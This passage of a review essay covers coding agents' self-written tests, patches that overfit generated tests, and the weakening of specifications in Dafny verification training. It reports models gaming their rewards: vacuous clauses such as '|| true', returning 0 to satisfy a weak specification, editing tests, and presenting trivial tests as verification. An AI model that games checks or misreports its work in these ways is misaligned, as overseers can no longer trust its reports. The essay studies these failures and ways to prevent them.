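Many of the tests that agents write don't check a result automatically. On solved issues, Claude Opus 4.5's test files averaged about 5 assertions and 20 statements that printed values. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more print statements than assertions. Running `print(f([-5, 2]))` on the faulty program displays 2 and leaves the model to judge whether that is right. Printing values can help the model understand the code, but it doesn't leave a check that someone else can rerun.

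Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions to ask for at least one test file, and GPT-5.2 then wrote tests on 466 tasks where it had previously written none. It solved 359 issues with each set of instructions, but the second set included 27 it hadn't solved before and left out 27 that it had. The researchers ran each set of instructions only once per task, so some or all of these changes may be due to chance. With a similar instruction, Gemini 3 Pro went from 371 solved issues to 366.

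Telling models not to write test files saved a lot of computation. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 304 issues instead of 317, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used 32.9% fewer and solved 291 instead of 300. Neither drop in solved issues was statistically significant, but the tests may still have helped. For Kimi, the uncertainty range for the change in the share of issues solved runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

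### Patches that fit only the generated test

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a patch passes a generated test but fails the benchmark's own tests, using 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. One system wrote a patch, and another system using the same model wrote a reproduction test from the issue report and the old code.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the withheld ones. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated tests and 58 of those (33.0%) failed the withheld ones. These are shares of patches that had passed a generated test, so they aren't comparable with Ceka and colleagues' percentages.

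The researchers then had the models revise unsuccessful patches or tests for up to 15 rounds. After revision, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of those failed the withheld tests. This raised the share of Claude's passing patches that failed the withheld tests to 64 of 251, or 25.5%. GPT-4o's share rose to 71 of 198, or 35.9%. Revision still gave Claude a net gain of five solved issues.

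Claude edited only the code in 18 of the 22 cases and took the shortcut of editing only the test in three. But code that passed the generated test usually didn't pass the withheld ones.

In one example, Django, a web framework, displayed a stored value as {'foo': 'bar'} instead of the valid JSON {"foo": "bar"}. The revised patch converted values to JSON and showed a placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test, which used a single ordinary value. The developers' test also included a value that couldn't be converted and required the page to display it as Python text, so the patch failed.

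The bug report hadn't mentioned such values, so it is debatable whether the patch misread it. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate failures caused by bad patches from those caused by weak generated tests. The withheld tests may also be too strict. Wu and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found tests that were tied to one implementation or checked for requirements missing from the issue descriptions. OpenAI chose those tasks because models performed inconsistently on them, so the audit doesn't show how common the problem is in the full set.

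An obvious remedy is to hide the generated test from the patch writer. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by giving the models only the pass or fail result. For Claude, the share of newly passing patches that failed the withheld tests fell from 14 of 22 to 8 of 14. For GPT-4o, it rose from 13 of 22 to 11 of 16. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they don't suggest that hiding the test is enough.

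*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the reproduction test before any contact with the agent that edits the code. After that, it shares only pass or fail results. The test writer can't copy from the patch, but both agents can still misread the issue in the same way, for example by taking "further from zero" as a request for -5. The test writer can also revise its expected result after repeated failures. This helps if the test is wrong, but it could also change a correct test to match a wrong patch.

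Current agents still submit bad patches after successful test runs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which covers ten models, 59% of failed first attempts followed a local run in which everything passed, with a range of 47% to 77% across models. These figures can't be used to judge how reliable a passing run is, because many successful attempts presumably followed one too. The agent also hadn't always written the passing tests. In 93 of 184 sampled failures where the last run passed and the agent claimed success, that run used the project's existing suite.

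An undetected mistake can also affect later work. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build software features in stages without telling them whether earlier stages had failed. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and the tests it wrote rarely covered earlier stages. Agents passed the tests for new behaviour in 22.6% of stages that followed a failure and 70.2% of those that followed a success, although harder features may explain some of that gap.

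### Using reproduction tests for diagnosis

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for better reproduction tests, but it begins with a discouraging result. An ordinary agent using GPT-5.4 solved 74 of 100 bug-fixing issues. When the researchers replaced its own reproduction step with one of three specialised test generators, it solved 71, 71 and 73. These differences are too small to show that the generators did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit.

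Some of the generated tests were correct but incomplete. In one issue, Django displayed Chinese characters as codes on both an editable form and a read-only page. The generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form, saw the test pass and submitted the patch, leaving the read-only page broken.

SWE-Doctor, the system that Guo and colleagues built in response, uses the tests differently:

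1. It divides the bug report into separate requirements and writes a test for each.
2. It runs the tests in a debugger and records where each failure arises, which values the program held and how the failure spread.
3. It gives these findings to the agent as information for writing the patch, and asks it to check every requirement before submitting.

Even a test with the wrong expected result can help reveal a bug. For example, f([-5, 2]) == 7 is useless as a target because no reasonable version of f can pass it. But stepping through the faulty program on that input would show it comparing -5 with 2 without taking absolute values, which is the bug.

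Across five models, SWE-Doctor solved an average of 75.7% of the bug-fixing issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary agent. On 107 harder issues from SWE-bench Pro, the gap was wider, at 59.4% against 50.5%. SWE-Doctor also cost more, averaging $0.43 per issue against $0.23 on SWE-bench Verified and $0.64 against $0.52 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the gain may therefore come from doing more work on each bug.

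A smaller experiment on 50 of the harder issues supports the idea that diagnosis matters. The full system solved 56%, compared with 48% when it used the same tests as targets without the debugging step, and 44% for the ordinary agent. The debugging step raised the success rate only on issues where the generated tests failed even on the developer's fix, from 40.6% to 53.1%. On issues with valid reproduction tests, the rate stayed at 60.0%. The gain is only about four issues, but it occurred where one would expect diagnosis to help, because tests that reject a correct fix are bad targets.

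### Diagnosis, proof and reward

A test that helps an agent diagnose a failure may still be poor proof that a patch works. An agent investigating a failure can look at the program's values and decide that the test's expected result was wrong. If a system uses the same test to accept or reject patches, a wrong expected result leads to a wrong decision. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that used generated reproduction tests to filter patches. Of the patches that the filter accepted, 47.8% were correct by the benchmark's standard, but it accepted only 20% of the correct patches available. Such a filter might be useful when there are plenty of patches to choose from, but it is a poor way to decide whether any one patch works.

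Training adds the risk that the model will game its tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, avoids most of this risk by grading patches with hidden tests. Its list of suspicious behaviour includes adding a test that can't fail and presenting it as verification. Such a test almost never affects the score, but the researchers record it as a sign of unreliable reporting. Weakening an existing test is more serious if the grader doesn't restore the original file, because the altered test can then hide something the patch broke.

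If the agent's own reproduction test supplied the reward, requiring it to fail first and then pass wouldn't solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues' revision procedure scored each pair of patch and test as follows:

score = 1/3 if the test fails on the old code + 1/3 if it passes on the new code + 1/3 × the share of changed lines that the test runs.

They used this score to choose between revisions, not to train a model. If someone did train on it and the agent had written the test f([-5, 2]) == -5, a patch that returns -5 would score 1, provided the test ran every changed line. The correct fix would fail the test and score at most 2/3. In a GRPO group containing both patches and that test, training would make the wrong patch more likely and the correct one less likely.

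## Weak specifications in formally verified code

The tests described so far run a program on particular inputs, so a wrong program can pass if it is right on those inputs. Formal verification proves that, for every allowed input, a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. But someone has to write the specification, and a weak one can be as easy to satisfy as a trivial test.

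### What a verifier proves

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Its specifications consist of preconditions, marked "requires", which limit the inputs a program must handle, and postconditions, marked "ensures", which the result must satisfy. This version of f has one of each:

```dafny
method f(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

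In one example, the task description asks for a program that returns the largest absolute value in a list, but the specification requires only that the list not be empty and the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so Dafny accepts it, and the proof is correct. Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical claims, called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. The task description plays no part in the proof, so Dafny doesn't check whether the program returns the largest absolute value.

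The same specification rejects a better program, one that returns the ordinary maximum. That program is right whenever the number furthest from zero is positive, but it returns -5 for [-5], which breaks the rule that the result can't be negative.

Two postconditions together exclude both programs:

```dafny
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> m >= Abs(a[i])
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |a| && m == Abs(a[i])
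```

Abs is a helper function that returns a number's absolute value. The first line requires m to be at least as large as every absolute value in the list, and the second requires m to equal one of them. A wrong program can satisfy either line alone, as the table shows.

| Program | m ≥ 0 | First line only | Second line only | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | meets it | meets it | meets it | meets it |
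| Always returns 0 | meets it | fails | fails | fails |
| Ordinary maximum | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Absolute value of the first number | meets it | fails | meets it | fails |
| Sum of all the absolute values | meets it | meets it | fails | fails |

A precondition can also weaken a specification by excluding too many inputs. If f had to handle only lists without negative numbers, returning the ordinary maximum would satisfy both lines.

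A specification is sound if it allows all correct behaviour and complete if it excludes all wrong behaviour. These properties correspond to validity and discrimination in tests. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both relative to an existing program. Let P be the set of input-output pairs that the program produces and S the set that the specification allows. The specification is sound if P ⊆ S and complete if S ⊆ P, and a Dafny proof establishes only soundness.

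By this definition, "ensures m == 0" would be a perfect specification of the program above, because it allows exactly what the program does. But the program is useless. A specification can therefore be sound and complete relative to a program and still fail to describe the task correctly.

### Rewarding the proof alone

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. They took about 20,000 programs, most translated from Python, and had Claude write a reference specification for each. They fine-tuned models of five sizes on 3,000 of these examples, then trained them with GRPO. The first version of the reward had one part for output that compiled and one for output that Dafny could verify.

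The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add clauses that could not fail. One specification included the postconditions "abc" == "abc" and 500 <= 5000. Another ended a condition with "|| true", which makes the whole condition always true. For a program that finds a marked cell in a grid, the model required only that each coordinate of the result lie between -1 and the edge of the grid, so any cell would satisfy the specification.

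The remedy was a further reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. To earn it, a specification had to meet two conditions, which Dafny checked:

1. It accepts every input that the reference accepts.
2. On those inputs, any result that satisfies its postconditions also satisfies the reference's postconditions.

The table gives the results on 512 held-out programs. The first figure in each cell is the share of specifications that Dafny verified, and the second is the share at least as strong as the reference.

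| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Reward for proof | Reward for proof and strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 41.6% / 22.1% | 86.0% / 27.0% | 72.4% / 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
| 7 billion | 53.3% / 27.9% | 89.1% / 30.7% | 78.1% / 49.8% |
| 14 billion | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

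When trained on the proof reward alone, the smallest model nearly tripled its verification rate, but its share of strong specifications rose by less than three percentage points. Yan and colleagues describe that share as falling throughout training, yet for all five models in the table it ended slightly higher than it was after fine-tuning. The clearest evidence of gaming is therefore the gap between the two measures, along with the empty clauses.

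Adding the strength reward reduced verification somewhat but produced many more useful specifications. The gains were smaller on harder programs that chained several functions. On these programs, the best 14-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded the reference 7.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% after fine-tuning.

Claude wrote the reference specifications that Yan and colleagues call "ground truth", and Dafny had checked only that the programs satisfied them. If Claude had written "ensures m >= 0" for f, a model could earn the full reward for strength by writing the same postcondition.

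One of the paper's examples also shows that specifications are hard to judge by eye. For the grid program, the model trained with the strength reward wrote a specification that the paper presents as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, it restricts results where both coordinates are -1 and results where neither is, but it allows a result such as (-1, 3), which the reference excludes.

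### Testing the specification

*SpecRL* replaces the comparison with a reference by tests of the specification itself, which its creators call spectests. Each one pairs an input with an output that the program can't produce, and a good specification should reject the pair. The method builds them before training:

1. A model proposes inputs for the program, including edge cases.
2. A computer runs the program on them and records the outputs.
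3. The model changes each output to a wrong value that a weak specification might allow.
4. If the existing specification rejects nearly everything, another model looks for weaknesses that the spectests missed, and the process repeats.

This resembles mutation testing, but it alters the program's outputs instead of its code. The researchers spent about $250 to make 58,256 spectests for 5,002 programs.

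A candidate specification earns 0.05 if the system can extract it from the model's answer, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if Dafny verifies it and up to 0.50 for the share of spectests it rejects. Candidates that alter the program, add assumptions for Dafny or contain an openly empty clause such as "ensures true" earn nothing. Without the rule against empty clauses, an empty specification that verified would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification.

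Suppose f has four spectests, all for the list [-5, 2], with the wrong outputs 2, 7, 0 and -5. The last column below shows a binary reward like the one in *Re:Form*, with the same total weight. For that column, suppose the reference specification contains only the first of the two lines given earlier.

| Specification | Wrong outputs rejected | *SpecRL* reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| m ≥ 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
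| First line only | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Second line only | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Both lines | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

Under the binary reward, a model that has matched the reference gains nothing by adding the second line, but the spectests still reward the improvement. Huang and colleagues give a real example, a program that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification constrained the result only when it was "true", and rejected two of eight spectests. The model trained with the binary reward wrote a specification that also handled a match in the first position, which earned the full reward but rejected only five. The specification from *SpecRL*'s model covered every position and rejected all eight.

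They compared the two rewards at four model sizes, starting from the fine-tuned models that the *Re:Form* team released. The table gives results for single attempts on 232 harder programs that were in neither method's training data. The first figure is the share of spectests rejected, and the second is the share of specifications at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Fine-tuning only | Binary reward | *SpecRL* |
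|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.7% / 0.0% | 17.0% / 0.2% | 19.0% / 0.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 17.8% / 0.1% | 19.5% / 0.4% | 22.2% / 0.6% |
| 3 billion | 17.1% / 2.3% | 17.8% / 2.6% | 22.7% / 3.5% |
| 7 billion | 18.2% / 2.9% | 17.6% / 3.0% | 24.3% / 5.9% |

*SpecRL* trains on spectests, so its lead on the first measure is unsurprising. Its lead on the second is better evidence because its rival trained on that measure. The absolute numbers are low, though. The headline 50% improvement in verification is a relative increase, from 11.2% to 16.8%, in the share of programs that the largest model could verify at least once in eight attempts.

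Spectests can't replace the proof. When the researchers removed the verification step from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, its specifications rejected 29.4% of the wrong outputs, up from 22.2%, but fewer of them passed verification than before reinforcement learning. A postcondition of "false" would reject every output, right or wrong, just as the test f([-5, 2]) == 7 rejects both the correct program and one that returns the ordinary maximum.

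Neither part of the reward can reveal a bug in the program. If f returned the ordinary maximum, *SpecRL* would record 2 as the output for [-5, 2] and might use 5 as one of the "wrong" outputs. The model would then get a higher reward for a specification that excluded the right answer. *SpecRL* acknowledges this limit, saying that it measures how tightly a specification describes the code, not what the code's author intended.

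Models sometimes write the intended condition anyway. Yan and colleagues tried their trained model on six small programs with bugs, including faulty versions of absolute-value and maximum functions. In three cases, Dafny rejected the program because it didn't meet the condition the model had written. Such a rejection is useful to a developer looking for bugs, but in training the model would have lost the verification reward.

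### Exploiting a specification someone else wrote

In the experiments above, the model gamed its reward by choosing what to prove. A model can also exploit a weak specification it did not write. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code for programming tasks that came with Dafny specifications. The reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. A check gave no reward to programs that changed the preconditions or postconditions or switched off verification.

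On held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Tan looked at the five held-out tasks whose outputs the system had saved throughout training. The model's answers had become short and repetitive, and two kinds of shortcut explained much of its behavior.

One task in a real training set had the same weak specification as f at the start of this section. Its only postcondition was that the result be at least 0, and the model returned 0. The check for cheating couldn't catch this because the model had changed nothing.

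In another task, the model had to calculate the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function containing the formula and required the result to equal that function's output, so the model called the function. Tan treats both this and returning 0 as specification hacking. Unlike returning 0, calling the helper gives a correct program, provided the formula is correct. The harm is that the model gets no practice at solving the problem.

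The audit was too small to show how much of the rise in reward came from shortcuts. Tan responded by changing the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 tasks from a wider collection on difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the source of the original training set.

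The same kind of training was then much less effective. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end. Weak specifications may have inflated the earlier result, but the filter had also removed the easiest tasks, and the new run required a different output format.

A 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and try up to four times did better, going from 5.4% of held-out tasks verified to 31.1%. Tan's abstract gives the improvement as 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% is the smaller model's final average reward from the single-attempt run.

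The filter reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A model checks whether each specification is faithful, and it could overlook a missing postcondition or make the same misreading as whoever wrote the specification.

### Keeping the specification out of the model's hands

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fix the specification before training begins. The model writes the program and the annotations that help the solver, such as loop invariants (facts that stay true on every pass through a loop). Before accepting a proof, the system extracts the specification from the model's answer and compares it with the original. It also searches for commands that make the verifier assume a claim instead of proving it.

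The reward gives partial credit for the proof obligations that a program meets. The system fixes the number of obligations in advance, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as an invariant that is simply "true". The full score ranks answers as follows:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
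| Proof of an altered specification | -1 to 0 |
| No answer | -1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | -2 or lower |

If the model replaced f's two postconditions with m >= 0 and returned 0, it would score at most 0, even if the code verified. An unfinished attempt at the real task could score higher.

A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way verified 93.5% of held-out programming tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, compared with 66.1% before training. The model reached 71.0% when trained in the same environment with a pass-or-fail reward. Both setups required the specification to stay intact, so the comparison measures the benefit of partial credit, not how often the model would have cheated without the checks.

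Ma and colleagues justify keeping the specification fixed partly by citing two other 2026 studies, *VeriEquivBench* and an examination of model-written specifications for the verifier VeriFast. According to them, both found that models weaken the specification when they write it as well as the code. Keeping the specification fixed prevents that, but it wouldn't have stopped Tan's model from returning 0. If the original specification is "ensures m >= 0", a program that always returns 0 earns the top score.

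### What proof leaves to be checked

With the right specification, a proof solves several problems that tests leave open. The two postconditions cover every list, so a wrong program can't pass by luck. Nobody has to think of [-5, 2] to catch a program that returns the ordinary maximum, or work out the expected result for each list by hand.

The specification still has to be right, and a model can repeat its misunderstanding of the task when writing it. If it takes "largest absolute value" to mean "largest value", it may require m to be at least as large as every number in the list and equal to one of them. Dafny will then prove that code returning the ordinary maximum meets both conditions. This is another false agreement, and it holds for every possible input. Yan and colleagues suggest translating the task description and the code into separate specifications, then checking that the two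 are equivalent. That would expose an empty specification, but not a misreading that affected both translations.

Programs that call f provide some protection against weak specifications. Dafny verifies a caller using only f's specification, not f's code, so a specification that guarantees only "m >= 0" isn't enough for a caller that needs the largest absolute value. Huang and colleagues think this is why training for stronger specifications also increased the number of complete programs that verified. This protection works only if some caller needs the missing property and the caller's specification is strong enough to require it.

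People can review a specification, and the two lines for f are easier to check than a long list of tests. Longer specifications take more work. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs. In SWE-Proof, a benchmark Ma and colleagues used for changes to real Python projects, the median specification is 117 lines long.

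SWE-Proof also shows that a proof may cover something other than the code people will use. Each task comes with a separate Python program that represents the behaviour needed to resolve a real software issue, and the verifier checks that program. The trained model verified every held-out example when verification was its only task. When it also had to repair the project, it completed 88.1% of the proofs, but only 72.5% of its repairs passed the project's withheld tests. These are the best scores on each measure and may come from different points in training. Some of the tests may be too strict, but Ma and colleagues still treat them as the main measure of success on the combined task because the verifier doesn't check the repair.

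## What software engineering learned about testing one's own code

A model that writes both a specification and a program can put the same misunderstanding into both. Software engineers warned about this problem in human programmers decades before models wrote code. In *The Art of Software Testing*, first published in 1979, Glenford Myers advised programmers not to test their own programs, for two reasons.

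### Reluctance and misunderstanding

Myers's first reason was that someone who has just built a program finds it hard to bring themselves to try to break it. The University of Auckland's lecture slides *Software Quality* (2015) repeat his comparison with writers, who know they shouldn't proofread their own work. His second reason was that a programmer who has misunderstood the task will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests.

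A colleague with no stake in the program would solve the first problem, but not the second if the colleague misread the task in the same way as the programmer.

Myers also told testers to write down the expected output before running the program. Otherwise they may accept a plausible wrong result because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see", according to O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, an extract from the book's second edition. This rule would stop someone from running the faulty f on [-5, 2], seeing 2 and deciding that it looks right, but it wouldn't help someone who already expected 2.

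Models can carry a misunderstanding from code to tests, as the "at most n" experiment showed. Reluctance is different, because a model can write weak tests without any pride in its work, simply because it is rewarded when tests pass. Huang and colleagues found that models were less likely to be misled by faulty code they had written themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models took pride in their code.

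### Confirmation bias in testing

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In software testing, this can mean choosing inputs likely to show the program working. A tester might try f([3, 7]) but never an empty list.

In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) reported two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tested software. They found substantial evidence that testers favored tests meant to show that the program worked over tests that challenged it. Across the group's studies, the ratio was about four to one. More expert testers showed less of this bias. Complete specifications seemed to help in only one of the two experiments, so their effect remained unclear.

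Pride in one's own work can't easily explain these results. In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), the same researchers also varied whether the programs contained errors, so the participants were evidently testing programs the researchers had supplied. Giving the program to another tester therefore doesn't remove the bias.

The four-to-one ratio doesn't measure how many bugs the testers missed. A tester might write f([-5, 2]) == 5 only to confirm that f works, and the test would still catch a program that returns the ordinary maximum.

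In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, Calikli and Bener found that people skilled in logical reasoning and hypothesis testing showed less confirmation bias, regardless of how long they had worked in development or testing. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about expertise, since skill and years of experience differ.

Calikli and Bener also used measures of developers' bias to predict which parts of a program would contain defects, drawing on five datasets from two companies. Calikli reported in *Research 2.0* that the bias measures alone predicted defects about as well as standard measures of the code and its history. But in another analysis, the two concluded that bias scores did not directly indicate how many defects the code contained. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that biased testing let the defects through,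 because people who reason poorly may also write more bugs.

*What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior* suggests having the project team review test suites and dividing the design and execution of tests among several testers. It studied dedicated testing teams, so its findings may not apply to developers who test their own code.

These experiments don't establish that models have the same bias. A model may write trivial tests simply because its reward favours them.

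### What programmers' own tests catch

Few developers follow Myers's advice literally. *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful*, a 2005 opinion piece in The Register, accepts that a programmer's tests may repeat a misunderstanding. But it argues that programmers should still do basic unit testing, because otherwise the separate testers spend so long on silly errors that they run out of time for the complicated ones.

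An experiment published in 1986 gives some support to both sides. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from the same description. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students received 15 example inputs with the expected outputs, and otherwise tested their programs however they liked. On average, they spent 15.7 hours on design and coding and 26.6 hours on debugging and testing.

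Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that very few failed, usually because of a single fault. After fixing those faults, the researchers ran every program on a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and even the worst passed 99.03% of them.

Of the students' 21 reliability estimates, 15 were too low, falling below even the worst program's actual success rate. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped testing, so it can't show how much of the reliability came from the students' tests. The 15 supplied examples were also outside evidence, which a model testing its own program may not have.

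### Why separate programmers failed together

Knight and Leveson studied N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Engineers had estimated these systems' reliability by assuming that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on the same input only once in a million.

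To test this assumption, the researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. They compared all 27 programs with a "gold" reference program that had already run on several million test cases. The experiment would have missed any mistake that the gold program shared with all 27, but such a mistake would only have strengthened the case against independence.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, this would have happened on about 127 tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

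About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, not the task description, which an earlier project had helped them correct. Students could make this mistake without copying each other, and programs from different universities often failed together.

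The shared faults may also have been the ones most likely to survive testing. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests tend to catch one person's random slips but miss the mistakes that many people naturally make. In their later reply, they add that people who write test data are likely to make these mistakes too. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

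### A calculation with hard and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically how separately written programs could fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². But θ(x) varies, because some inputs are harder than others.

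Suppose half of all programmers misread f as the ordinary maximum and the rest make no mistakes. Suppose also that the number furthest from zero is negative in one list in ten. The misreading gives a wrong answer only on those lists.

| Number furthest from zero | Share of lists | One program wrong | Two programs both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 10% | 50% | 25% |
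| All lists | 100% | 5% | 2.5% |

If we knew only that each program is wrong 5% of the time and assumed independence, we would expect both to be wrong on 0.25% of lists. The true figure is ten times higher. In general,

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ,

which here is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice some dependence is almost certain.

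The same arithmetic applies if a tester replaces the second programmer. Suppose the tester has never seen the program and also misreads the task half the time. The tester's expected results are then wrong for 5% of all lists, but for 50% of the lists where the program is wrong. When the programmer has misread the task and the tester misreads it too, both expect the ordinary maximum, and this false agreement lets the faulty program pass. Two language models with correlated errors would fail in the same way.

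Adding more programs to a vote can make the result less accurate. If 60% of programmers misread the task, a majority vote of three programs is wrong about 65% of the time on lists where the number furthest from zero is negative, and larger groups are wrong more often. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect for any input that more than half of programmers get wrong.

They had no data on how θ varies in real projects, so they invented plausible distributions. Under one of these, voting among five programs cut the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by more than five orders of magnitude.

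A later model by Littlewood and Miller suggests how to do better. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that the model gives each development method its own difficulty function, which is the chance that a program developed that way fails on a given input. Suppose one group of programmers makes mistakes only on lists that contain negative numbers, and another only on lists that don't. Their programs would never fail on the same list, which is better than if they failed independently. This benefit depends on the groups finding different inputs hard, which assigning the work to separate people doesn't guarantee.

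### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process and that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one pair of identical faults.

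Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. In their experiment, some programs had failed on the same input because of faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code. They also argued that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and so left programs less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification did. One of the critics was on the team for a NASA study of 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent.

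The objection that the participants were students is fairer, since most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. But the participant with the most experience of real-time programming made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other applications, and they didn't conclude that N-version programming was useless.

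Their data show a large benefit from voting. The average program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while the average group of three, using a majority vote, failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed about once. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were still considerably less reliable than some single programs.

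The disagreement therefore matters most to people who need extremely high reliability and want to claim it by multiplying failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at that level. A second program can still be a useful check on ordinary software, even though agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

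Cost used to limit such checks. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper and that people have started experimenting with them. But if one model writes all the versions, there is less reason to expect their mistakes to differ than there was with versions written by 27 students.

### Independence in standards and in practice

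Engineering standards treat independence as more than a matter of using different people. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, distinguishes three kinds:

- Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to check, how and when.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

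The last two mainly address motive and pressure, while technical independence addresses misunderstanding. In training, the nearest thing to financial independence is a tester's reward that doesn't rise when the coder's programs pass. Code-A1's opposing rewards meet this condition, but they don't give the tester its own understanding of the task.

Separation can also block useful information. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately written programs in the A320, A330 and A340, while Boeing decided against them for the 777. Keeping the programs independent would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing relied on that communication to catch mistakes in the requirements. A tester model that can't ask questions has a similar disadvantage, because nobody will correct its misunderstandings.

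The evidence on cost and benefit mostly concerns separately written versions of the same program, not separate testers. In one experiment that Littlewood and colleagues review, a second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused. Writing two versions doubles the coding work, but some other costs rise less, and comparing the versions' outputs can make testing cheaper. Littlewood and colleagues say there is too little public data to tell whether the same effort spent on a single version would have improved reliability as much. Civil aviation guidelines reflect this uncertainty by allowing a manufacturer to replace some standard checks with separately written programs only if it can demonstrate the benefit it claims.

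## Independent evidence for checking self-written tests

Even when one model writes the code and another writes the tests, the tests can be wrong, because separate models can make the same mistake, just as separate programmers do. Checking the tests requires an anchor, which is evidence about correct behaviour that doesn't come from the model whose code is being graded, such as the reference solutions in Code-A1. The table compares six kinds of anchor.

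| Anchor | Where the knowledge comes from | What it catches best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests checked by people | people who read the task | wrong expected results, including shared misreadings | careful work, repeated often |
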